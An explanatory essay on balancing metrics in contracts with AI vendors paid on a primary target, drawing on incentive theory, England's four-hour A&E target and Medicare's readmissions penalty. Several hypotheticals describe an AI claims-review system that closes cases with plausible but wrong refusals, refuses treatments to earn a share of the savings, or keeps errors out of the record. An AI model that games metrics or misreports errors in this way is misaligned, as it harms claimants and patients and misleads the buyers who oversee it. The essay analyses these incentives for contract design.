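# Balancing metrics in contracts with AI vendors paid on a primary target

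## Why a vendor paid on one target needs a second measure

A balancing metric is a secondary measure that shows whether pursuing a main goal does harm elsewhere. In a contract, it usually carries a penalty. The main goal is the primary target, the result that earns a vendor most of its pay, such as cases closed or spending avoided. AI companies now sell services on these terms. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has given some of them a share of the spending that their reviews of treatment requests avert. Economists have studied in theory since the early 1990s whether secondary measures keep such a vendor from neglecting what the primary target leaves out, and hospital payment schemes have provided two decades of practical evidence.

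Suppose an insurer hires an AI company to settle customers' disputes over claims and pays $10 for each case the company's system closes. The company can have the system check every document against the policy and pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, or let it send a plausible refusal and mark the case closed. The company collects $10 either way, and the second approach leaves time for another case. The invoice shows how many cases the company closed, but not how many it closed correctly. The insurer could add a second measure, such as the share of customers who reopen their case within a month, which would reveal some of the wrong decisions. Whether the company would then work differently depends on how much money is tied to that measure and how closely it tracks wrong decisions.

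### Where balancing measures come from

The term "balancing measure" comes from quality improvement in health care, in which hospital staff change their routines step by step and track the effects. In the 1960s Avedis Donabedian sorted the measures of care into structure (a hospital's staff and equipment), process (what staff do for patients) and outcome (what becomes of the patients). This scheme still predominates, according to Toulany and Shojania's *Measurement for Improvement*. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit that teaches these methods, uses outcome and process measures and adds balancing measures, which its *Model for Improvement* describes as showing whether a change that improves one part of a system causes new problems in other parts. For example, a hospital that shortens the time patients spend on a ventilator after surgery should check that doctors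 are not putting the breathing tube back in more often, and one that shortens stays should watch its readmissions.

Toulany and Shojania describe a clinic that installs a computer alert to discourage doctors from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics and judges success by antibiotic use. Its balancing measures might be visit length, since doctors now have to explain why they are not prescribing, and dissatisfaction among patients who expected a prescription.

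In the improvement work that IHI's guidance covers, nobody's pay depends on the measures. IHI recommends a handful of them, typically four to ten, and just enough data for a team to learn whether its change is working. The team collects the data for its own use. *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement* (Solberg, 1997) distinguishes this from measurement for accountability, where outside parties choose the results that matter to them and the data seldom show how anyone reached those results. Putting a balancing measure in a vendor contract makes it a measure for accountability. Once money depends on the number, the vendor has a reason to improve it by any available route, including gaming, which means improving the recorded measure without improving what it stands for.

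Even where no money was at stake, improvement teams rarely used balancing measures. Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues (2018) collected reviews of the evidence in *Balancing measures or a balanced accounting of improvement impact*. Of 121 studies of efforts to reduce patient falls and catheter infections, only one measured any unintended consequence. Of 34 studies of improvement methods in surgery, none reported on unintended consequences. In their own interviews, mostly with Scottish improvement experts, a policy maker recalled a safety program with forty-nine pages of measures, of which perhaps two or three were balancing measures.

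The same interviews also revealed harms that appeared only after a change was made. Toma and colleagues call these unpleasant surprises, to distinguish them from trade-offs, which a team expects when it plans a change. One maternity provider described a policy of inducing labor at 40 weeks to prevent stillbirths. Women having elective inductions then filled all the beds, leaving none for women who urgently needed induction for medical reasons. Toma and colleagues recommend a planned pause after the start to look for such effects. A buyer writing a contract is in a harder position than a hospital team, because it has to name its measures before the work begins and can attach penalties only to harms that somebody foresaw.

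### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of why a single paid target pulls work out of shape. A principal (the buyer) hires an agent (the vendor) who has several tasks and decides how much effort to put into each. The principal cannot see the effort. It sees imperfect measurements of some tasks, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit. The agent then raises its effort on each task *i* up to the point where

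αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

Here αᵢ is the pay for one more unit of task *i*, and the right-hand side is the agent's cost of one more unit of effort on that task. When two tasks draw on the same pool of time, more work on one makes the other more costly. A higher rate for the measured task therefore reduces effort on the unmeasured one, even though its pay hasn't changed. This is called substitution, which means moving effort, patients or cases from unpaid or unmeasured work to paid work.

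In the extreme case, an extra hour of work is equally burdensome to the agent on either task, so the agent works on both only if the buyer pays the same rate for each. If the buyer cannot measure one task, the rate for that task is zero, and the agent will divide its time sensibly only if the rate for the other is also zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind a then-current dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. There was also cheating. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found to have given her students test answers to improve her own rating.

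Their remedy is to weaken the reward for the measured task, not to add a second measure. A buyer who wants more of some task can reward it or weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it. If the buyer cannot measure the task at all, it can only weaken the competing rewards. The best rate on the measured task equals the value of that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces, scaled down further if the measurement is noisy and the vendor dislikes risk. The best rate can therefore be zero even when the buyer has a perfectly reliable measure of the task it pays for.

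Home remodeling is their example. A homeowner could easily write a bonus for finishing on time into the contract, and delays are common and miserable, yet such clauses are surprisingly rare. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that the unmeasurable part of the job (courtesy, attention to detail, helpful advice) is essential. Any bonus for punctuality would then move all of the builder's attention to punctuality, and the best contract pays a fixed price. In commercial construction, where clauses on timely completion are common, they point to greater standardization, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. (They concede a rival explanation: homeowners often change the plans midway, which would void a deadline.)

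The fixed price works in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work, and will divide it as the principal asks unless a pay rate favors one task over another. That assumption fits an employee or a conscientious builder better than a software company, whose owners earn most on a flat fee when it does the least the contract allows. Their paper also suggests two remedies that suit a software company better. The buyer can split the job, giving one party strong incentives to do the work whose results are easy to check and paying someone else a salary to do the rest. Or the buyer can measure the neglected work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully too. A balancing metric is a form of this second remedy, so its value depends on how well the buyer monitors the neglected work.

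This argument assumes that tasks compete for effort, but some tasks help each other. A nurse hired to improve one measured outcome at a hospital may also improve several unmeasured ones. When effort on the measured task makes the other task easier, the buyer should strengthen the reward. Sherry (2016), in *A Note on the Comparative Statics of Pay‐for‐Performance in Health Care*, analyzed schemes that pay hospitals or doctors partly by measured results, and found that a rewarded service is certain to increase only if it is the only one rewarded. When a scheme rewards two or more services, they compete with one another as well as with unrewarded work, and any of them may increase or decrease.

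The blog Healthcare Economist illustrates this with three preventive services. A payer rewards the first and second equally, but the second takes less time, so doctors may provide more of the second and less of the first. Doctors also provide less of the unpaid third service, unless it usually happens in the same visit as the second. Sherry advises rewarding few measures and choosing ones whose work also produces other things the payer wants. This is a reason for a buyer of AI services not to add many balancing metrics, since each paid metric takes up some of the vendor's attention.

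It is harder to say how often work on one task helps another in practice. Sherry, Bauhoff and Mohanan, in *Paying for Performance When Health Care Production is Multi-Dimensional*, compared districts in Rwanda before and after a randomized roll-out of performance pay. They found improvements in some rewarded services and some unrewarded ones, with no sign of substitution. Richardson (2013), in *Quality-based payment in health care*, likewise saw little substitution in the early American and British schemes, but he noted that providers had little to gain at the margin, because either the sums were small or most practices already met the targets. Weak incentives should produce little substitution, so the results of those schemes are poor evidence about a vendor that earns nearly everything from one target.

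Richardson also argues that payers should reward the qualities that existing pay does too little to encourage, although they tend to reward the ones they consider most important. Patients notice how long a doctor spends with them and may change doctors over it, but few can tell whether a prescription was appropriate, so a payer's money does more good when it rewards appropriate prescribing. By the same reasoning, a balancing metric for an AI vendor should measure errors that nobody would otherwise complain about.

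### A vendor with 100 hours

Suppose the vendor that earns $10 per closed case has 100 hours, and a careful case takes two hours while a hasty one takes one. The vendor can earn $1,000 by closing 100 cases hastily or $500 by closing 50 carefully. For an AI company, the hours stand for whatever is scarce, such as human reviewers, computing time or engineers' attention.

Suppose the buyer can always tell a careful case from a hasty one and pays a bonus for care. A careful case takes two hours, enough time to close two hasty cases for $20, so the bonus has to exceed the $10 fee itself. A $3 bonus would not change the vendor's choice, because 50 careful cases at $13 bring in $650, while 100 hasty cases in the same time bring in $1,000. At the $10 threshold, the buyer spends $1,000 on 50 cases, the same amount that used to buy 100.

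Buyers, though, can rarely see how carefully a vendor works, and they catch only some of its errors. Suppose the buyer pays the bonus on every case in which it finds no error, and that careful cases contain none. The vendor then also earns the bonus on any hasty case the buyer doesn't fault. If the buyer faults three in four hasty cases, the bonus has to exceed $20 to make careful work more profitable. If it faults six in ten, the bonus has to exceed $50. If it faults only half, no bonus is large enough, because the hasty vendor gets 50 of its 100 cases past the buyer, earns as many bonuses as the careful vendor, and keeps the fees on the other 50.

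A charge for each error does better. If one hasty case in five is wrong, the hasty vendor makes 20 errors in its 100 hours. It also earns $500 more than a careful vendor would, so a buyer that finds every error has to charge more than $25 for each to remove that advantage. A buyer that finds only half of them has to charge more than $50, or five times the fee, for each one it finds. Careful work at $10 a case also brings in only half of what the vendor used to earn, so the vendor may leave. Raising the fee to $20 would keep it, but would also double the extra earnings from haste, and the charge would then have to exceed $50 per error even if the buyer found every one.

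A balancing metric restrains a vendor from taking a shortcut only if the vendor's expected loss is larger than its gain. To test this for any shortcut, the buyer adds up the vendor's extra pay on the primary target and the costs it saves, then compares the total with the penalty multiplied by the chance that the metric detects the harm.

A vendor can also profit from the error itself, not only from the time it saves. If it keeps a tenth of the price of every treatment it refuses, wrongly refusing a $5,000 treatment earns it $500, however long the review took. A $50 penalty that would deter the vendor in the example above would do little to deter this one.

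US procurement officials work under a rule with a similar logic. Under *Structuring multiple-incentive contracts*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, a contract with several incentives should force the contractor to make trade-offs among cost, technical performance and delivery, because emphasizing only one can weaken the government's control over the others. An incentive too small to affect the contractor's decisions won't force a trade-off.

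### Five ways to tie a balancing metric to pay

A contract can use a balancing metric in five ways. Under report only, the vendor discloses the metric but its pay doesn't depend on it. A composite score is a weighted sum of several measures that sets the vendor's pay. With a quality multiplier, a quality score sets a percentage that applies to all of the vendor's pay. A gate is a minimum for the balancing metric, below which the vendor earns nothing, or no bonus, on the primary target. Under a clawback, the buyer takes back the payment for a single case that turns out to have been decided wrongly.

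The table applies each form to the 100-hour vendor at the original fee of $10. It assumes that one hasty case in five is wrong, that careful cases are always right, and that the buyer finds every error. The last assumption favors the buyer.

| Form | Terms in this example | Hasty work earns | Careful work earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | Vendor discloses its error rate | $1,000 | $500 |
| Composite score | $1,000 times a score, half for volume (cases out of 100) and half for accuracy | $900 | $750 |
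| Quality multiplier | Pay falls to 90% if accuracy is under 90% | $900 | $500 |
| Gate | No pay if accuracy is under 90% | $0 | $500 |
| Clawback | Vendor returns the $10 fee for each wrong case | $800 | $500 |

Only the gate makes rushing unprofitable. To do the same, the multiplier would have to fall below 50%, and the clawback would have to take back more than two and a half times the fee.

The composite score is the most deceptive of the five because volume affects it more than accuracy does, even when the two have equal weights. The hasty vendor has twice the volume of the careful one, while accuracy ranges only from 80% to 100%, so accuracy would need more than 71% of the weight for the careful vendor to score higher. In theory, a well-designed set of measures can align the two sides' interests perfectly if both can verify every measure, as Budde (2007) showed in *Performance Measure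 Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*. But Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, found that the best contract weights trade off fit with the buyer's goal against the risk that noisy measures impose on the party being paid.

Gates cause problems too. A vendor facing the 90% gate can mix hasty and careful work. By closing 33 cases of each kind in 99 hours, it reaches exactly 90% accuracy and earns $660, compared with $500 for consistently careful work. The buyer gets only the minimum accuracy it specified. When the vendor is just short of 90%, a single case decides the whole $660, so it has a strong incentive to dispute a recorded error or keep an error out of the record. A vendor with no hope of reaching 90% gains nothing by improving from 70% to 80%.

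A clawback has no such cliff, because the vendor loses the same amount for each wrong case. But someone has to establish which cases were wrong, one at a time. If the buyer takes back only the fee, the vendor also loses only the hour it spent on a wrong case, compared with declining it. If the buyer finds half of the errors, the hasty vendor in the table returns $100 of its $1,000.

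## England's four-hour emergency target

Since 2004, England's public health system, the National Health Service (NHS), has judged accident and emergency (A&E) departments above all by the share of patients who leave within four hours of arriving. Hospitals might sacrifice the quality of treatment, which is much harder to measure, to meet this primary target.

### The rule and the pressure behind it

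The government announced a four-hour limit in 2000. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within that time. The government lowered the share to 95% in 2010.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called the system behind the target "targets and terror". From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for every trust (an NHS organization that runs one or more hospitals), and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. The rating combined a few key targets with a "balanced scorecard" of other indicators. Bevan and Hood point out that a trust could still hold the top rating of three stars while one of its clinical services was scandalously bad.

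Later the NHS added fines. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% target in a week paid $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours, against average revenue of $140 per emergency patient. So a hospital with 1,000 patients in a week owed nothing if 50 of them were late and $15,300 if 51 were. But managers and doctors told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried every day to get the highest share of patients they could through within four hours, so the four-hour limit probably mattered more to staff than the 95% target.

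Hospitals reorganized around the four-hour limit. They installed software that tracked each patient's wait and changed the color of the patient's name on the screen at, say, three hours. Most departments also employed someone to warn doctors that a decision was due.

### Departures just before the deadline

The share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In records of 735,588 visits to 15 trusts, covering May and June of each year from 2003 to 2006, the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%. But the average visit became 8.6 minutes longer after adjustment, and 30 minutes longer for admitted patients. Patients saw a doctor only one minute sooner. The share leaving in the last 20 minutes before the deadline rose from 4.7% to 8.4%, and among elderly patients it reached 17.3%.

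Such a spike can have several causes. Staff may hurry patients who would otherwise have stayed five or six hours, which is the purpose of the target. They may also keep a patient who could have gone home after three hours until the four-hour limit is near, or record 3:58 for a patient who left at 4:10. The longer average visit suggests that hurrying does not fully explain the spike, although a rise in patient numbers or testing could also have lengthened visits.

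The evidence on false records is mixed. Officially, 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported doing so, according to Bevan and Hood. Some of that gap may come from patients' memories. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of recorded times in later data, which should be spread evenly if nobody is adjusting them, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which exposed them to fines they could have avoided with a little false recording.

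Bevan and Hood found other practices described in inspectors' reports and surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled scheduled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. To meet a separate rule that emergency patients must reach a bed within 12 hours of admission, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common these practices were, because nobody systematically audited the figures and most of them came from the trusts being judged.

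The worst harm they report was a clear case of substitution under a different time limit. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

### Fewer deaths, and more admissions

It would be easy to conclude that the four-hour target was bad for patients. Gruber and colleagues found that it saved lives.

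They had no hospitals without the target to compare, and no systematic national records of waits from before 2004, so they estimated the target's effect from the spike itself. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval, using 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They then fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect. The curve estimates how many patients would have left in each interval in between without the deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened the average visit by 7 minutes, and by 59 minutes for the patients it moved from after the deadline to before it. This is consistent with the longer visits in the 15 trusts, because those records compare calendar years, while the curve estimates the effect of removing only the deadline,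 with staffing and software unchanged.

Admissions and deaths need another step, because patients who would have stayed beyond four hours are sicker on average than the ones they join. Gruber and colleagues split the rate they observed among patients leaving in the fourth hour into three parts:

observed rate = rate without the target + composition effect + distortion effect

The composition effect comes from adding sicker patients to the group leaving in the fourth hour. The distortion effect is the change in what happens to the same patients. As an invented example, suppose that without the target hospitals would admit 30% of patients leaving in the fourth hour and 50% of those leaving later, and that the target moves enough of the later patients into the fourth hour to make up a quarter of that group. Mixing alone raises the group's admission rate to 35%. If hospitals actually admit 40%,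 the other five percentage points are the distortion effect.

Gruber and colleagues found that the target distorted admissions, raising them by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. Lengths of stay and numbers of procedures did not rise significantly, so they regard the extra admissions largely as placeholders that stopped the clock. Treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%, but deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. A year later, the risk of death among affected patients was 8.7% instead of 9%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, translates this into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. If the benefit lasted only that one year, each year of life gained cost the government $43,000.

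Two comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these patients. Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses and found that the target shortened waits most and prevented the most deaths among the severest diagnoses, but raised admissions no more for them than for others. On days when wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths hardly changed.

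The calculation assumes that the patients staff hurried were typical of everyone who would have stayed past four hours. Age and arrival by ambulance fit that assumption, but previous illness was 4% worse among the hurried patients, which would, if anything, make the method understate the lives saved. The assumption that the target did not affect patients who stayed well past the deadline seems more doubtful. If staff neglected these patients once they were late, the patients' death rate would be too high to serve as a benchmark, and the method would overstate the lives saved. But performance was close to 95% in those years, so there were few such patients.

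### The indicators of 2011

The government tried to balance the target before the period covered by Gruber and colleagues' data. In December 2010 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, announced eight clinical quality indicators for A&E. HSJ, a trade magazine for NHS managers, reported that seven were new and the eighth was the four-hour measure in its relaxed form. Matthew Cooke, the national clinical director who introduced the indicators, wrote that they should "remove the isolated focus on faster care", as quoted at the time by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation.

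Five of the indicators had minimum thresholds. The Department of Health's *Performance management of NHS A&E services using the clinical quality indicators* (2011) set out how they would count from July 2011.

| Indicator | A hospital fell short if | Weight in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in A&E | More than 5% of patients stayed over four hours | Compulsory every quarter |
| Time to initial assessment | More than 5% waited over 15 minutes | None, once total time was met |
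| Time to treatment | Half of patients waited over 60 minutes | None, once total time was met |
| Unplanned return visits | Above 5% | One of these two had to be met |
| Patients leaving unseen | 5% or more | One of these two had to be met |

The last column follows from the Department's rule. The Department sorted the indicators into a timeliness group (the first three) and a patient impact group, and asked hospitals to meet one indicator in each. It then made total time compulsory, to avoid a deterioration. A hospital that met the four-hour threshold therefore passed the timeliness group, and its times to assessment and treatment could not change the result. An emergency department where 12% of patients left without being seen could still pass if few patients came back.

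The thresholds also went into hospitals' standard contracts, but the Department's letter set no charge per patient for the new indicators, whereas a late patient could cost a hospital $300. The Department conceded that data for the indicators had been poor. Two months in, the government still called the four-hour share a key measure in its press release, *New figures shine a light on A&E quality*. For 2012–13 the indicators moved to local monitoring, which left the four-hour standard as the only national measure, according to HSJ's *Four hour target sole national A&E measure for 2012-13*. NHS Digital's *Methodology for producing the A&E clinical quality indicator* (2016) still described monthly statistics on the indicators, so they ended up as report-only measures.

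The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, later complained that the target had come to "loom over every other measure", and Cooke agreed. The indicators were in national use for only a year, with weak consequences and poor data, so a buyer can learn little from their failure about what a secondary measure with a real penalty would do. The spike before four hours was still there in 2011–13.

### The target in 2026

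NHS England (2026) confirms that the official standard remains 95% within four hours, despite a plan to replace it with ten measures. Hospitals as a group last met it in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the share at 70.8% in 2022–23, the lowest point, and 74.9% in 2025–26. Since 2023 NHS England has set interim targets that hospitals might reach: 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and a yearly average of 85% by 2028–29. Hospitals have missed every one that has come due. The National Audit Office notes that a target for March alone ignores the winter, when performance is usually worse.

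The national share also depends on the mix of patients. Minor injury units and similar centers meet the four-hour limit for about 97% of patients, and major departments for 60.9%. The minor units handled 32% of visits in 2010–11 and 37% in 2025–26. With the earlier mix, the latest national figure would be about 73.5%, so a percentage point or more of the reported performance comes from the shift toward easier cases.

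Patients who need a bed are the most likely to wait more than four hours. In October 2025, 30.0% of patients admitted from major and specialist departments were dealt with within four hours, compared with 67.7% of those sent home (NHS England, 2025). Very long waits have also become much more common. The King's Fund (2018), a health think tank, counted 66,000 patients waiting more than 12 hours in 2012–13 and 262,000 in 2016–17. By 2025–26, about one visit in ten to major and specialist departments lasted that long, up from about 3% before the pandemic. The National Audit Office traces much of the delay to full wards and slow discharges, and nobody has measured how much the four-hour target added. But the target gave hospitals no credit for shortening a wait that had already passed four hours. NHS England set its first numerical target for 12-hour waits only in 2025, at no more than 10% of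 visits.

For years, the published figures on 12-hour waits were also measured from the decision to admit, not from arrival. The King's Fund noted that, by this measure, 12-hour waits affected fewer than 0.1% of emergency admissions.

### Cases on either side of a deadline

A timeliness clause in an AI contract, such as the 72-hour standard in WISeR, Medicare's program of AI reviews, also separates cases close to the deadline from the rest. Cases close to the deadline get attention, some of it at the expense of others. Gruber and colleagues found that when many patients were nearing the four-hour target, newly arrived patients who needed long visits waited longer, while new patients with quick problems did not.

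Suppose a vendor must decide 95% of requests within 72 hours, and its one free reviewer can take either a request that has waited 71 hours or one that has waited 90. Taking the newer request avoids a breach, but the older one has already missed the deadline, so deciding it wouldn't improve the vendor's reported result. The older request therefore stays in the queue as long as others keep approaching the deadline. If the vendor were charged for every hour past the deadline, it would take the older request first, because that request is already adding charges and the newer one isn't yet.

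Replacing the threshold with an average doesn't solve this. The King's Fund described four fictional emergency departments that were dysfunctional in different ways but had the same average wait of 173 minutes. A buyer needs to see the whole distribution of waits, measured from when each request arrives.

The four-hour target prevented deaths mostly among patients with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment, so speed was valuable in itself, even when the decision was a placeholder. Speed alone has much less value in a payment decision. Emergency departments under pressure met the target by admitting patients, which erred on the side of care. A vendor reviewing requests can meet a time target by refusing them, and it also earns more from refusals if it is paid a share of the spending it prevents.

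## Medicare's penalty for hospital readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals whose patients come back too often within 30 days of going home. A hospital can avoid the penalty by preparing patients better for discharge, as Congress intended. It can also keep returning patients out of inpatient beds, or record its patients as sicker so that more returns seem expected. Critics fear that some of the patients hospitals kept out have died. Medicare has a balancing metric for that harm, because it also bases some of its payments on hospitals' death rates, but much less money depends on deaths than on readmissions.

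### How the penalty works

Congress created the program in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010, which gave hospitals two and a half years' notice of the first penalties. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and now also cover chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hip and knee replacements, and heart bypass surgery. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains in its online guide *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that it counts unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge, whatever the diagnosis and whichever hospital admits the patient.

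For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio:

ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

The expected number is what an average hospital would have had with patients of the same age, sex and recorded illnesses. The predicted number is CMS's estimate for the hospital itself. It leans toward the average, especially for small hospitals, whose records may reflect luck. The federal regulation, which the eCFR publishes online, bases the penalty for each condition on this product:

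penalty = base payment per patient × number of patients × (ratio − 1)

CMS used to subtract 1, but it now subtracts the median ratio of hospitals with a similar share of low-income patients. It adds up the amounts for all the conditions and divides the total by Medicare's payments to the hospital for all inpatients. Medicare then cuts every such payment by that percentage for a year, including payments for unrelated illnesses. The cut was capped at 1% in the first year, and the cap has been 3% since fiscal year 2015.

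A hospital owes money if it does worse than its benchmark on any one of the six conditions. Because CMS compares hospitals with one another, many have to pay even if all of them improve. In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, Medicare is penalizing 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 78% a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*).

These are the first penalties to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now enroll more than half of Medicare's members. Healthier people tend to join those plans. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (2026) explains that hospitals in areas where many people had joined were therefore judged on sicker patients, and that diagnoses alone didn't fully show the difference. CMS will also add sepsis to the program, according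 to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Hospitals will receive confidential estimates for two years before sepsis affects their pay in fiscal year 2030.

### The price of a readmission and the price of a death

Suppose a hospital treats 500 heart failure patients at a base payment of $7,000 each, and 100 of them would be readmitted at an average hospital. CMS predicts 105 for this hospital, so the ratio is 1.05 and the penalty is $175,000. That is $35,000 for each of the five excess readmissions, or five times the payment for the original stay. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, explains in its *Online appendixes* (2018) that this multiplier is one divided by the national readmission rate. The multiplier is therefore five at a rate of 20% and would be twenty at a rate of 5%.

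Most hospitals lose less than this for each additional readmission. CMS adjusts its estimates toward the average, so preventing one readmission lowers the predicted number by less than one. A hospital whose penalty would be well above the 3% cap saves nothing by preventing one more, and neither does a hospital already performing better than its benchmark.

Medicare rewards low death rates separately, through a hospital score that combines many measures. Abdul-Aziz and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Medicare Hospital Readmission Penalties and 30-Day Combined Excess Readmission and Mortality*, wrote that Medicare's policy rewarded preventing readmissions more than ten times as strongly as reducing deaths. According to the medical news site MDedge, excess readmissions could cost a hospital up to 3% of its payments, and high mortality up to 0.2%. Medicare now redistributes 2% of hospitals'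 base payments according to the combined score, only part of which depends on deaths.

The price test from the 100-hour vendor applies here too. Suppose a recent heart failure patient comes back to the emergency department short of breath, and the hospital can either readmit the patient or send them home. Sending them home avoids up to $35,000 in penalties and gives up a payment of about $7,000, so the hospital gains up to $28,000, plus what the stay would have cost. If a death cost a tenth as much as a readmission, or $3,500, the hospital would come out ahead financially even if the patient were certain to die. These sums are rough because the ten-to-one ratio describes a hospital's whole exposure, not a single patient, but the gap is wide enough that a much better estimate would give the same answer.

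Deaths can improve a hospital's readmission figure, because a patient who dies at home cannot be readmitted. A hospital that keeps frail patients alive sends home more people who may need another admission. Glance, Li and Dick (2017), in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, report that many clinicians therefore think the measure is unfair to hospitals with low mortality. Glance and colleagues ranked New York hospitals on a measure that counts either a death or a readmission as a bad outcome, so a death no longer improves a hospital's result.

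The payment for mortality therefore fails the price test, and hospitals that behaved well did so for other reasons. The doctor who decides whether to readmit a patient rarely receives any of the money, and professional duty and the risk of a lawsuit encourage caution. Researchers have spent a decade studying whether those reasons were enough.

### Patients who return without a readmission

A returning patient does not count as a readmission if the hospital treats them in the emergency department and sends them home, or keeps them under observation, which Medicare pays for as outpatient care. Observation patients often stay in the same wards as admitted patients, under the same doctors.

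*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) looked for this substitution in the records of 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. Most of the researchers worked for the federal health department, which oversees the program. Readmissions for the three original conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2016), a letter to the journal, objected to the study's conclusion that these trends were unrelated. On the face of it, the 2.1-point rise in observation stays could account for more than half of the 3.7-point fall in readmissions.

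Zuckerman and colleagues had two reasons for their conclusion. First, the growth in observation stays did not change significantly after the law. It was 0.020 percentage points a month before the law and 0.025 in the two and a half years after it, while the monthly decline in readmissions went from 0.017 points to 0.103. Second, hospitals that increased their use of observation more did not reduce readmissions more, which they would have done if they were replacing readmissions with observation stays.

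Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, counted every kind of return to the hospital after about three million stays between January 2012 and September 2015. Over that period, the monthly trends add up to about one fewer readmission, one more emergency visit and one more observation stay per 100 discharges, so total returns rose. They concluded that hospitals were working harder to treat returning patients without admitting them. But their data start after the steepest fall in readmissions had begun and include no conditions outside the program, so the study cannot show whether emergency visits would have grown without it.

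Both studies started from patients whose first stay was an ordinary admission. If a hospital keeps a patient under observation the first time, a later return doesn't enter Medicare's calculation. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, corrected for this by counting observation stays both as first stays and as returns. They used 8.9 million hospital stays and compared the conditions Medicare first penalized with others it did not.

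| What counts as a stay | Change in readmissions, penalized conditions | Change, other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points | −0.35 points |
| Admissions and observation | −0.66 points | −0.76 points | +0.10 points (not significant) |

Counting observation stays eliminated more than half of the decline in readmissions for the penalized conditions and all of the program's apparent effect. Sabbatini and colleagues also found that readmissions fell more at hospitals exempt from the program than at hospitals in it.

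*Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hospitals used observation stays to avoid the penalty. Observation grew from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospital stays for the penalized conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for similar conditions without a penalty. After the penalties began, it grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the penalized conditions, or about half a point over two years. Wright and colleagues think Medicare's auditors are a likelier cause of the growth than the penalty. The auditors were reclaiming payments for short admissions, whatever the condition, that they thought should have been observation stays. They identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal year 2013, compared with $521 million in readmission penalties in fiscal year 2022.

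Wright and colleagues also argue that a hospital that used observation systematically would lose more than it saved, because treating a stay as observation can reduce its payment by more than 75%, while the average readmission penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of Medicare patient revenue. That holds for a hospital that moves patients to observation wholesale, but not for one that moves only returning patients with a penalized condition. In the earlier example, such a hospital would give up $5,250 per patient to avoid a penalty of up to $35,000. The better evidence against selective substitution is therefore that Wright and colleagues found so little of it.

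Some also suspect that hospitals send returning patients elsewhere. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (Islam, Morshed and colleagues, 2019) notes that readmissions to a different hospital increased after the program began, that these readmissions are associated with longer stays and more in-hospital deaths, and that hospitals may be discouraging patients from coming back. But the penalty gives hospitals little reason to do this, because CMS counts a readmission against the hospital that discharged the patient, even if a different hospital admits them.

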